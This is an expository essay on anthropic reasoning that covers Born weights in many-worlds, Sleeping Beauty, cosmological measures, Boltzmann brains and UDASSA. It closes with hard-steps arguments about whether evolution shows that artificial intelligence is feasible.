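The evidence for quantum mechanics depends on how branches are weighed. If someone gets nine As in ten trials, that result has a 38.7% chance if A has probability 0.9 and a 1.0% chance if A has probability 0.5, so it would ordinarily favour 0.9 by about 40 to 1. *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant* sets out the general form of this reasoning, in which credence concentrates around the observed frequency as the number of trials grows. But if every record occurs on some branch whatever the weights are, the fact that *someone* got nine As favours neither hypothesis. Many-worlds would then undermine the experimental evidence that led people to believe it. Treating weights as probabilities avoids this problem, because nine As then favour 0.9 by about 40 to 1 again.

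In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch tried to justify this treatment with an argument about rational choice. *Three kinds of branching universe* (Wallace 2005), an unpublished paper that Wallace warns he may no longer endorse, gives the core of the argument. Suppose a particle's decay and its survival have equal weight, and an agent can choose between a bet that pays $1,000 if the particle decays and one that pays $1,000 if it doesn't. Once the bet is settled, a machine erases all trace of what the particle did and which bet she chose. Either bet then leads to the same final state, in which she has the money on one branch and lacks it on another of equal weight. If she cares only about having the money afterwards, she has no reason to prefer either bet, so she treats the two results as equally probable. She doesn't care about the erasure either, so the conclusion should hold without it.

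If the A branch has weight 0.9 and the other branch has weight 0.1, we can divide the A branch into nine branches of weight 0.1 each. Nine of the ten equally weighted branches then have result A, so A has a probability of 0.9. This assumes that the agent doesn't mind extra branching in itself. Wallace defends the assumption by arguing that nobody could keep track of all the microscopic branching, and that in quantum mechanics there is no definite number of branches.

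Mallah (2008), in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*, objects that the argument depends entirely on the premise about equal weights. The agent may not care about the details that the machine erases, but they could still affect her probability of winning, which she does care about. The philosopher David Albert offered a deliberately silly example in which a branch's probability is its Born weight multiplied by the observer's body mass. Wallace calls that rule irrational because the agent would want her luckier future selves to gain weight against their own wishes. Mallah answers that if body mass really affected probability, those future selves would want the same thing. He adds, correctly it seems, that the lack of a definite branch count doesn't prove that Born weights are probabilities, since there might be no probabilities at all.

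Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, questions whether rational agents have to maximise a weighted sum. An Everettian gambler knows that every outcome will be real, so her choice is more like dividing goods among a group than like an ordinary bet on which outcome will be real. Price imagines a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second option leaves no child worse off, but many people would prefer the first because it is fairer. This is a serious objection to a rule for choosing between sets of future branches, but it has less force against a credence about which branch one is already on.

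The philosopher Charles Sebens and the physicist Sean Carroll start from that credence. Someone who has made a measurement but hasn't looked at the result is already on one branch but doesn't know which. Their central premise is that her credence about one part of the world shouldn't depend on changes to other parts that don't affect it. Suppose A and B have equal weight, and a screen in another room shows a heart on the A branch and a diamond on the B branch. If the symbols are swapped, the premise implies that her credence in A shouldn't change. Her credence that the screen shows a heart shouldn't change either, since heart and diamond have equal weight in both arrangements. But the heart is on A before the swap and on B after it, so she should give A and B equal credence. Unequal weights again require dividing the heavier branch into equal parts.

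Adlam and Barandes deny that a symmetry can settle the matter in this way. A dartboard looks the same when rotated, but that is no reason to expect evenly spread darts from a player who favours the upper left. The spread depends on the symmetry of the throwing. In a branching universe, they argue, all the branches exist and no process selects one as ours, so nothing corresponds to the throw. They make the same point with a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red. Until someone picks a marble, 43% is only the proportion of red marbles and not the probability of anything.

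Another option is to accept the weights without a derivation. The philosopher David Papineau, whom Price quotes, proposed in 1996 that Everettians should stipulate that Born weights guide rational decisions. He argued that nobody has a good explanation of why chances should guide decisions in a single random world either. Price disagrees about the single-world case. He compares probabilities to a map of where to find water, since both exist to guide people who are uncertain. The Everettian therefore first has to identify something for people to be uncertain about.

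Adlam and Barandes also reject the stipulation. They argue that branches emerge from the quantum state as tables and chairs emerge from chemistry, so a physicist can't stipulate the branches' weights as a basic law, just as one can't make it a basic law that all tables are yellow. They also say that past success can't justify the weights, because any sequence of past results is followed by every possible sequence of future results on some branch or other.

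Adlam and Barandes extend this objection to anthropic arguments in general, and it would count against SSA as much as against Born weights. It may be too broad. Suppose a machine makes ten copies of a sleeping woman and puts nine in red rooms and one in a blue room. Nothing selects which copy she is, but if each copy bets on red, nine of the ten win, which looks like a good reason for her to bet that way. The example doesn't answer the objection to the Born rule, however, because it depends on counting copies, and branches have no definite count.

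So the derivations all seem to need some premise about probability that the bare theory doesn't contain. Even Ridley (2025), who defends many-worlds in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, rejects the existing derivations. He offers his own, based on a version of quantum mechanics that treats both directions of time alike. Wallace's 2026 chapter gives a more modest reason to use the weights. He argues that philosophers find objective chance obscure on every account of it, and that if quantum mechanics is correct, science has been measuring squared amplitudes when it measures chances. The calculations below therefore assume the Born weights, which someone who believes in a single random world also needs.

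### Conditioning on a history

In quantum mechanics, the share of histories like ours that have feature F is still w(H and F) / w(H), where w is the Born weight and H includes our records of the past.

Suppose the experimenter's first nine results were all A. Branches with that record have a weight of 0.9^9, or about 0.387. Those on which the tenth result is also A have a weight of 0.9^10, or about 0.349, which is 90% of the first weight. If her first nine results were all B, branches with that record have a weight of only one in a billion, but the tenth result is still A on 90% of that weight, because conditioning on a history cancels out its rarity.

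A person who believes in a single random world gets the same answers, because she treats the Born rule's 0.387 and 0.349 as *chances* and divides them in the same way. Textbooks often say that a measurement collapses the quantum state, leaving only the observed result. Wallace explains that, after decoherence, collapse is an optional shortcut, because discarding the other branches and rescaling the weights gives the same predictions as keeping all the branches and dividing their weights.

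This also holds for long histories. If civilisations keep control in 40% of histories like ours by weight, as in the earlier example, the chance in a single random world would also be 40%. Coming to believe in many-worlds is therefore no reason to change a forecast. Many-worlds also doesn't justify "quantum immortality", the idea that observers should expect always to survive, because branches where they die still count towards the total.

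### Does our evidence favour many-worlds?

The two pictures lead to the same expectations, but many-worlds contains far more observers. Suppose we have equal credence in a single random world and in many-worlds, and the first measurement gives B. B had a 0.1 chance in a single world, but in many-worlds someone was certain to see it. If our evidence is only that someone saw B, the odds move to 10 to 1 for many-worlds. If the result had been A, they would have moved to 10 to 9, still for many-worlds. After ten measurements, a particular record with nine As gives odds of about 26 to 1. Every possible result would favour many-worlds, so the experiment can't be a fair test of it.

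Bradley's *Confirmation in a Branching World* (2011) treats a quantum measurement as a way of learning which branch one is in, subject to the same selection effects as drawing a sample from a population. The evidence is then that an observer drawn from the branches saw B. If the branches are given Born weights, this evidence has a probability of 0.1 in many-worlds too, so the odds stay even.

SIA seems to bring the problem back. If we count one observer per branch, SIA favours many-worlds by 2 to 1 after one measurement and by 1,024 to 1 after ten, before anyone looks at the results. A lamp with 99 patterns would raise these odds further, which is a good reason to distrust them.

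Philosophers have debated this problem through Sleeping Beauty. "Halfers" say Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and "thirders", who reason according to SIA, say it should be 1/3. In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), Peter Lewis argues that her two wakings after tails resemble two branches, because in both cases one person's experience divides and she loses track of where she is. Everettians divide a person's probability between her branches. If the two tails wakings must also share the 1/2 that belongs to tails, Beauty must be a halfer, so Lewis concludes that thirders can't accept many-worlds.

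Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply that one can consistently be both a thirder and an Everettian. Lewis disputes this in *Reply to Papineau and Durà-Vilà* (2008). Bradley sides with the halfers and argues that thirders can't avoid the automatic support for many-worlds. In *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2012), Alastair Wilson accepts Bradley's account of quantum evidence but defends the answer of 1/3, arguing that people have overlooked the role of objective chance in the puzzle. In his 2015 reply, which has the same title, Bradley rejects both Wilson's defence of 1/3 and his claim that the two cases differ.

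Weighting observers by their branches offers a way out. Carroll's post *Quantum Sleeping Beauty and the Multiverse* (2014) gives the rule that he and Sebens favour:

**credence in being a given observer = weight of her branch / sum of the branch weights of all the observers she might be**

If a quantum coin decides how often Beauty wakes, the heads branch has a weight of 1/2 and contains one waking. The tails branch also has a weight of 1/2, and both of its wakings have that full weight because they lie on the same branch. Dividing each waking's weight by the total of 3/2 gives it a credence of 1/3, which is the thirder answer.

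The same weighting removes SIA's preference for many-worlds. Before anyone looks at the first result, many-worlds contains one observer with weight 0.9 and one with weight 0.1. Their total weight is 1, the same as for the one observer in a single random world. After an observer sees result B, many-worlds contains an observer of weight 0.1 with her evidence, and a single world had a 0.1 chance of containing one. The odds between the two theories stay even at both points, and describing the branches more finely doesn't change them.

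This solution assumes that an observer on a branch of weight 0.1 counts for exactly as much as a 0.1 chance of an observer, which goes further than Carroll's rule for credences within one world. Mallah thinks that observers should count in proportion to the amount of consciousness on their branches, and he admits that nobody knows whether this would match the Born weights. Still, anyone who accepts the weights as probabilities has little reason to reject the solution's assumption.

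Weighting also preserves SIA's preference for populous worlds, which matters when the chance of life is unknown. Suppose intelligent life had a 50% chance of arising anywhere in the universe on one hypothesis and a 0.1% chance on another, and would produce the same number of observers in either case. In a single random world, our existence favours the first hypothesis by 500 to 1 under both SIA and FIC. In many-worlds, both hypotheses guarantee observers on some branch. Someone who uses FIC and treats all the branches as one population learns nothing from the existence of observers. Someone who uses weighted SIA compares 0.5 with 0.001 and still favours the first hypothesis by 500 to 1. Under FIC, many-worlds can therefore change what we infer about unknown chances from our existence, though it doesn't change forecasts based on known chances.

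## How can observers be counted in an infinite universe?

Born weights divide a total among quantum branches, but a single branch may contain infinitely many galaxies. If infinitely many civilisations in that branch keep control of advanced AI and infinitely many lose control, the share that keeps control is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

In *Eternal inflation and its implications* (2007), the cosmologist Alan Guth uses whole numbers to illustrate the problem. In the usual order (1, 2, 3, 4...), the fraction of odd numbers approaches 1/2 as the list grows. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6... also includes every whole number exactly once, but its fraction of odd numbers approaches 2/3.

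The same thing happens with civilisations. If we list nine that keep control, then one that doesn't, and repeat this forever, the share that keeps control approaches 90%, as in world A. If we instead repeat one that keeps control and 99 that don't, the share approaches 1%, as in world B. Both lists contain infinitely many of each kind, so they could contain exactly the same civilisations. Infinite versions of A and B therefore have the same number of civilisations that keep control and the same number that don't, and differ only in how these are arranged.

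If the universe is infinite but looks much the same everywhere, the obvious order in which to count observers is by their distance from some point. As a sphere around that point grows, the share of observers of a given kind inside it approaches the same value whichever point is chosen. Many cosmologists suspect that the universe is not this uniform.

### Pocket universes

Inflation is a burst of extremely fast expansion that most cosmologists think came before the hot early universe. A high-energy state of space, the false vacuum, drives it. In Guth's simplified picture, a region of false vacuum triples in length, and then a third of it decays into a "pocket universe", which has its own big bang and looks like an entire universe from inside. The other two thirds are each as large as the original region, and each repeats the process, so the next step produces two pocket universes, the one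 after that produces four, and so on without end. Guth argues that nearly all models of inflation behave this way.

Cosmologists choose a clock, count everything that happens before it reaches some cutoff, and see what the proportions approach as they move the cutoff later. They need to choose a clock because pocket universes don't form in a single agreed order. No signal can pass from the birth of one to the birth of another, so under relativity, which came first depends on how the observer is moving. The choice of clock is the core of what cosmologists call the measure problem.

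Guth's earlier paper *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics* shows how much a cutoff can matter, using a toy model in which 2^n pocket universes form at step n. Suppose each pocket has one hasty civilisation, which reaches our stage at age 10 and loses control, and one careful civilisation, which reaches it at age 13 and keeps control. In pockets aged 10 to 12, a cutoff at a fixed time counts the hasty civilisation but not the careful one. Since the number of pockets doubles at each step, eight times as many pockets have reached age 10 as have reached age 13, so 1/9 of the civilisations counted, or 11%, keep control. If we instead include the whole history of every pocket that formed before the cutoff, the share is 50%.

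### The youngness paradox

The proper-time measure counts whatever happens before a cutoff time, as measured by ordinary clocks spread through the original region and started together. Guth puts the growth time of the false vacuum at around 10^-37 seconds, so one second contains about 10^37 growth times and multiplies the number of pocket universes by exp(10^37). Because of this growth, almost all pockets have only just formed at any cutoff.

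Guth then asks whether our visible universe contains a civilisation more advanced than ours. If a civilisation needs at least a time t_min after its big bang to reach our level, our pocket must be at least that old. If our pocket also contains a civilisation one second ahead of us, it must be at least t_min plus one second old. Pockets of that age are rarer by a factor of exp(10^37), so we should be practically certain that no one is ahead of us.

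The arithmetic is right, given the growth time, and the argument works even with a lead much shorter than one second. A lead of 10^-35 seconds reduces the number of pockets by a factor of e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. Guth assumes a sharp minimum time for simplicity and says that a gradual one wouldn't change the result. But a gradual minimum would create another problem. Suppose civilisations can arise a billion years sooner by luck, but with only a 10^-100 chance. The measure multiplies the number of pockets a billion years younger by about exp(3 × 10^53), which far more than offsets the low probability. So we should expect to live in a much younger pocket than we do.

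Astronomers can check that prediction because younger pockets are hotter. *Bubble collisions and measures of the multiverse* (2011) points out that, under this measure, we would almost certainly have found background radiation warmer than the 2.73 degrees above absolute zero that we observe. It concludes that the measure is inconsistent with our world. Guth remarks that his result might explain why searches for alien signals have found nothing, but he considers it more plausible that the measure is wrong. Most cosmologists agree, with good reason, because the same reasoning that predicts we are the first civilisation also predicts the wrong temperature for the background radiation.

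Nothing in physics seems to require this clock either. In *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Easther and Lim (2007) find that in perfectly symmetrical inflating space the paradox is an artefact of how one slices spacetime into moments, although it returns if some physical field picks out a preferred slicing. The bias is harmless for some questions. *Self-Organised Localisation* (2021) studies a field that has practically the same value in a new pocket as in one 13.7 billion years old, so an excess of young pockets hardly affects the result. The bias does matter for questions about civilisations, because civilisations take time to develop.

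### Measures with a weaker bias

The scale-factor measure replaces elapsed time with the amount of expansion. Each time lengths grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), the volume of false vacuum grows by a factor of about e^3, or 20. That much expansion takes a tiny fraction of a second during inflation, but about 14 billion years at the present rate in our part of the universe. A delay of a billion years therefore reduces a civilisation's weight by only about a fifth, and a delay of a million years by about 0.02%. If careful civilisations took a million years longer than hasty ones, their share would fall from 50% to about 49.995%.

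The causal-patch measure follows a single path through spacetime and counts only events inside its patch, the region from which a signal could reach some point on the path. It then averages over the paths that could have begun from the same starting state, weighting them by their quantum probabilities. This removes the extra weight given to being young, but the answer can depend on the starting state. The measure also limits how much a civilisation spread across many galaxies can count, because it includes only the part inside the patch. In our universe, the patch excludes anything happening today more than about 17 billion light years away, because signals sent from there now will never reach us.

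Even a weak bias leads to a strange result. Suppose experimenters put people to sleep and toss a fair coin for each, waking them after a minute if it lands heads and after a billion years if it lands tails. Under the scale-factor measure, about 55% of the wakings follow heads, because the cutoff arrives before some of the long sleepers wake. A person should therefore give heads a credence of 50% before going to sleep and 55% on waking, even though she always knew she would wake. The physicist Raphael Bousso and colleagues concluded that time must end at the cutoff, so that some sleepers never wake. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, show that one can instead let time continue forever and define the probabilities as limits. Their approach is consistent, but it requires a rational person to accept an odd bias about a fair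 coin, which they call time-delay bias, in which reports that arrive sooner get more weight.

Cosmologists haven't settled on a measure. Huang (2026), in *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape*, notes that the choice of weighting drastically changes the predicted energy of empty space. He proposes weighting a universe by how long it could contain observers, regardless of how many it has at once, because observers share memories and talk to one another. Under that rule, worlds A and B would get equal weight if their habitable periods were equally long, and our chance of keeping control would stay at 45.5%. Huang claims that astronomers can test his weighting's predictions, but not that it is better than the others.

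### Boltzmann brains

A universe that lasts long enough will also produce observers by accident. In the standard model of cosmology, expansion accelerates forever and new stars eventually stop forming, but empty space keeps a tiny temperature. Very rarely, random fluctuations in its heat will briefly form a working brain with false memories. Cosmologists call this a Boltzmann brain. *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality* (Shimon, 2025) gives the usual estimate of the chance as e^-α, where α is the energy in the brain's mass divided by the thermal energy of empty space. For a one-kilogram brain, α is about 3 × 10^69. The chance is minute, but because space keeps growing forever, the expected number of such brains in an expanding region has no limit, while the number of ordinary observers there is finite.

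If we are equally likely to be any observer with our memories, the cosmology implies that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. But our reasons for believing the cosmology come from memories of doing science, and a Boltzmann brain's memories are false. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, use Sean Carroll's term "cognitive instability" for reasoning that undermines itself in this way.

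Many cosmologists therefore reject any combination of theory and measure that makes most observers Boltzmann brains. A measure fails this test if it forever follows a fixed group of galaxies and the space between them. The scale-factor and causal-patch measures can pass, but only if empty space decays into some other state faster than it produces brains. That would allow roughly exp(3 × 10^69) years for the decay, but nobody knows whether it will happen in that time.

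Shimon proposes a different solution. Physicists can describe the same universe as static, with particles that grow heavier instead of space that expands, and he argues that ordinary observers vastly outnumber Boltzmann brains under that description. But he also says no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. It is hard to see how the number of brains could then depend on which one we use, so the different result probably comes from how the brains are counted.

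### Must a theory make us typical?

These tests assume that a theory becomes less credible if it makes observers like us rare. Hartle and Srednicki deny this in *Are We Typical?* (2007). They compare two theories, one on which Jupiter's atmosphere contains far more intelligent beings than Earth and one on which it contains none. If H is the number of humans and J the number of Jovians, treating ourselves as a random draw multiplies the first theory's likelihood by H/(H + J), which nearly rules it out before anyone has looked at Jupiter. They call this the selection fallacy, because nobody drew us from a pool of humans and Jovians. They add that two human authors can't apply the factor twice, because they weren't independently drawn from such a pool.

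On their view, our evidence is only that *at least one* observer has our data. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through N cycles, each of which is red or blue and has a chance p of containing an observer. The probability that someone sees red is 1 - (1 - p)^R, where R is the number of red cycles. This has the same form as the FNC formula and saturates in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, and we start with equal credence in a theory on which all of them are red and a theory on which only one is, and then see red.

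| Chance of an observer in each cycle | Someone sees red if all are red | Someone sees red if one is red | Credence that only one is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99.996% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | about 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, we learn nothing from seeing red, although 999 of the 1,000 observers would have seen blue if only one cycle were red. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) applies a formal model of many observers to the same case and gets 1/1001, the same answer as for a random draw.

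In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) traces the disagreement to what the probabilities describe. Suppose one region contains an observer who sees D1 and 999 regions each contain an observer who sees D2. The probability that someone sees D1 and the probability that someone sees D2 are both 1, so they add up to 2, even though no single observer sees both. Page requires each theory to give probabilities for what *I* observe that add up to 1, which here are 0.001 and 0.999. He agrees that no lottery took place, but he thinks we may calculate as if one had, just as believers in many-worlds calculate as if only one branch were real.

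Page's strongest argument is that Hartle and Srednicki's rule, like FNC, fails in a large enough universe because someone would have our data whichever theory were true. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) applies this argument to ordinary experiments. Under Hartle and Srednicki's rule, the strength of a laboratory result would depend on how many other laboratories exist in the universe, and building a second laboratory would make the results of both less conclusive. This seems a decisive objection to treating "someone has our data" as our whole evidence.

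It doesn't follow that a theory has to make us typical. Page accepts that a theory on which we are rare can still be favored if its prior probability is high enough, and *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) makes the same point about the Jovians. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) leaves the Jovians out of the reference class because we already know that we are human. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) treats typicality as a hypothesis to test against the data, and finds no good reason to assert it in a multiverse.

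SIA gives the plausible answer in both examples because it counts only observers who have our data. Both theories about Jupiter predict the same number of humans, so the odds stay even. The all-red theory predicts 1,000 times as many observers who see red as its rival does, so the credence in the rival is 1/1001, whatever the chance that an observer arises in each cycle. But SIA also brings back the presumptuous philosopher problem, and it can't compare two infinite universes. Counting how often our data occur, per cycle or per galaxy, would give the same two answers without favouring larger universes.

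### Weighing observers in bits

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, and later the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed a rule that weights observers by how often they occur without first choosing a cutoff. They call it UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Imagine a computer program that generates a whole world and then picks out one observer's experiences. If we wrote programs by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of k bits would come up with a probability of 2^-k. UDASSA uses this as a weight:

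**weight of a description = 2^-(bits to generate the world + bits to find the observer in it)**

An observer's total weight is the sum over all the programs that pick out her experiences.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses nearly the same rule but keeps only the shortest description. He estimates that it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 to pick out Earth from the planets, and 33 to pick out one human. The total, 111 bits, is tiny compared with what modern physics explains, so a theory that describes a vast universe can still be the best one even though we are hard to find in that universe.

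The second term also rules out trivial explanations. A very short program can write out all the whole numbers in binary, one after another, and the resulting string contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of our universe. But stating where that record begins takes as many bits as writing out the record itself, so the program doesn't explain our universe.

Suppose a world has N places, and n of them contain observers with exactly your experiences. Labelling one place out of N takes log2(N) bits, so each copy has a weight of 1/N. Together the copies have a weight of n/N, the same as a single observer whose label takes log2(N/n) bits. With 1,024 places, labelling one copy takes 10 bits, and 16 copies together have the same weight as one observer with a 6-bit label. If both the number of places and the number of copies double, the combined weight stays the same.

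We can apply this to worlds A and B by treating the civilisations at our stage as the copies and assuming that the programs for A and B are equally long. A has 1,000 habitable planets, as in the earlier hermit example.

| | Planets in A | Planets in B | Cost of finding us in A | Cost in B | Chance that we keep control, UDASSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is denser | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.6 bits | 0.2 bits | 2.0% | 2.0% |
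| B is larger | 1,000 | 90,000 | 6.6 bits | 6.6 bits | 45.5% | 2.0% |

UDASSA gives the same answer as SIA when civilisations like ours are more common per planet in B, the same case in which the hermit's reasoning supported SIA. It gives no weight to extra size, so it avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem.

The same approach changes the conclusion about Boltzmann brains. Locating a particular brain in the heat of empty space takes about 4 × 10^69 bits, because specifying its position means singling out an accident that rare, whereas locating an ordinary human takes little more than Hutter's 111 bits. McQueen and Müller describe a related theory, Müller's Algorithmic Idealism, under which we should expect ordinary experiences to continue however many Boltzmann brains exist. McQueen objects that the theory's central probabilities aren't well defined, because it doesn't make clear what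 "self" they apply to.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, conclude that the number of Boltzmann brains is no reason to reject a cosmological theory. Someone who starts out treating every possible state of the universe as equally likely will expect the order around her to disappear at any moment, even if the universe contains no Boltzmann brains. A prior that favours short descriptions prevents this, and works equally well in a universe full of Boltzmann brains. If they are right, the Boltzmann brain test rejects theories because of a problem that actually comes from assuming that all copies of an observer count equally.

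In an infinite universe, UDASSA still gives a finite answer, because there are only so many short labels and most places must have long ones. Places with short labels count for more, so the answer now depends on the labelling, as it depended before on the order of the list. The labels depend on the programming language. Mathematicians have proved that changing the language alters the weights by no more than some constant factor, but Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that such constants can be large. In the denser case, worlds A and B differ by a factor of only 90, or about 6.5 bits, and two reasonable languages could easily differ by more than that.

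## Does our own evolution show how often planets reach advanced AI?

The two example worlds had fixed numbers of civilisations at our stage, 10 in A and 900 in B. Nobody knows the real number, and Earth is the only planet we have seen produce such a civilisation. Even so, some writers have reasoned from Earth's history that because evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, engineers, who can plan, should be able to build it before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that animal minds show that AI is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers gave a similar argument in 2010.

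Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument assumes evolution wasn't extraordinarily lucky. They compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human minds, and most planets with life develop intelligence. Under "Hard Intelligence", only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. Whichever hypothesis is true, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

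If intelligence is hard in this sense, engineers can't count on repeating what evolution did, because they might have to simulate vast numbers of failed planets to get one success. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the animals on even one planet, ours, have about 10^25 neurons between them. Simulating a billion years of that neural activity in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems, but this might reduce the computation by 5 orders of magnitude or by 25. Shulman and Bostrom therefore doubt that brute-force imitation of evolution will work. The better argument for AI is that a problem evolution solved without great luck can't be extremely hard for engineers, but this argument depends even more on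 whether evolution had great luck.

### What SIA and SSA make of our existence

In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. Observers could easily have lived on a planet without sonar, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar isn't very hard to evolve. If we are undecided between 1% and 100% of inhabited planets having sonar, finding it here favours 100% by 100 to 1. If we ask the same question about intelligence, finding it here favours neither figure under SSA if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, because all of them find intelligence on their own planet.

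Under SIA, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by about 10^1000 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't hard. Our late arrival is the main limit on how easy SIA implies intelligence is. If intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet where it had taken 4.5 billion years, so SIA favours moderate difficulty over extreme ease.

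Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such strong conclusions from almost no data may be a reason to look for an alternative to SIA. But the two hypotheses differ in how densely civilisations occur, and the hermit argument supported SIA in cases of that kind. Anyone who found that argument convincing should also accept SIA's conclusion here, however presumptuous it sounds. FIC does not lead to this conclusion as long as the universe has well over 10^1000 suitable planets, because someone would then probably evolve even under Hard Intelligence.

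People who reject SIA have to look for evidence that observers need not have found.

### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Intelligence must have evolved in the lineage that led to a planet's observers, but it need not have evolved in others. Clever animals in other lineages are therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, just as the repeated evolution of sonar is for sonar.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution probably didn't need extreme luck to get from the first nervous systems to minds like those of octopuses, crows and elephants. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named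 Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, may be comparable to great apes in intelligence.

All these animals could still owe their intelligence to luck that they share with us. Eyes, for instance, have evolved many times, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That wormlike ancestor may also, by a fluke, have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Shared luck could also come from the environment. If birds and mammals could become clever only after an asteroid removed the dinosaurs, crows and elephants benefited from the same asteroid as we did.

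The step from crows or elephants to humans might also be hard. No other living species has taken it, but this is weak evidence that the step is hard, because humans drove many species to extinction and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. The first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second. Crow and octopus brains may also work in ways that don't scale up, just as chess programs beat grandmasters with methods that are useless for most other tasks. These animals are therefore evidence about the middle stages of the evolution of intelligence, and much weaker evidence about the origin of life, the origin of complex cells or the last step to human intelligence.

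### Hard steps

The dates of the steps provide a second kind of evidence. In 1983 Carter noticed that intelligent life took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. The Sun's lifetime depends on its hydrogen, which has nothing to do with the speed of evolution, so it would be a coincidence if evolution typically needed about that long. If it typically needed much less time, we should have appeared when the Sun was young. Carter therefore concluded that it typically needs far longer than a star lasts. On this view, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do must produce it before their star dies.

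Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, develops this into a model. Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T, its "window", and intelligence requires n steps in a fixed order. Once a step becomes possible, it has a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time, so the average wait is 1/λ. A step is "hard" if this wait is much longer than T. The probability density for the steps to happen at times t1, t2 and so on is

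**λ1 e^(−λ1 t1) × λ2 e^(−λ2 (t2 − t1)) × ... × λn e^(−λn (tn − t(n−1)))**

For hard steps, every exponent is close to zero and every exponential is close to 1. The density is therefore roughly λ1 × λ2 × ... × λn, whatever the times are. So on planets where all n steps succeed within the window, every ordered set of times is equally probable. It is as if someone had thrown n darts at random at a line of length T. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces with an average length of

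**T / (n + 1)**

The last piece, from the arrival of intelligence to the end of the window, has the same average length as the others.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the result with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. In his example, someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. Three of the locks normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among the people who succeed, these three locks each take about the same time on average, as would a lock that normally takes a million years.

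The spacing therefore contains almost no information about how rare success is. The chance that a planet completes all n steps is approximately T^n × λ1 × λ2 × ... × λn / n!. With a window of 5.5 billion years and five steps that each take 100 billion years on average, about one planet in 240 million succeeds. If each step takes a trillion years on average, only about one in 24 trillion does, but the average spacing on the successful planets is almost the same.

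Carter originally assumed that Earth would stay habitable for another 5 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models cut this to about 1 billion, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter. For a 5.5-billion-year window with 1 billion years left, setting 5.5 / (n + 1) equal to 1 gives n = 4.5. The chance that at least 1 billion years remain is (4.5/5.5)^n:

| Hard steps | Average gap, billion years | Chance that at least 1 billion years remain |
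|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 in a billion |

The time Earth has left to support life rules out dozens of hard steps but hardly distinguishes between small numbers. Having exactly 1 billion years left is only about 2.2 times as probable with five steps as with one. Shulman and Bostrom put the limit at fewer than eight. Carter, who uses a window of about 6 billion years, favours four to eight. He finds that five fit best if all our evolution happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars. His six candidates are the origin of life, cyanobacteria (which make oxygen from sunlight and water), eukaryotes (whose cells have nuclei), sex, large animals and humans.

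The model also limits how many hard steps could be recent. If there were five hard steps and the last was human intelligence, the other four fell at random times in the previous 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contained at most one hard step. This is encouraging for AI because the earlier steps matter less to engineers, who can build computers without reinventing the cell.

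But the dates can't reveal every kind of luck. Suppose nervous systems always evolve quickly, but only one design in a billion can evolve into a mind like ours, and whichever design comes first prevents the others from evolving. Most planets would then never produce such a mind, and the few that did would show no sign of delay.

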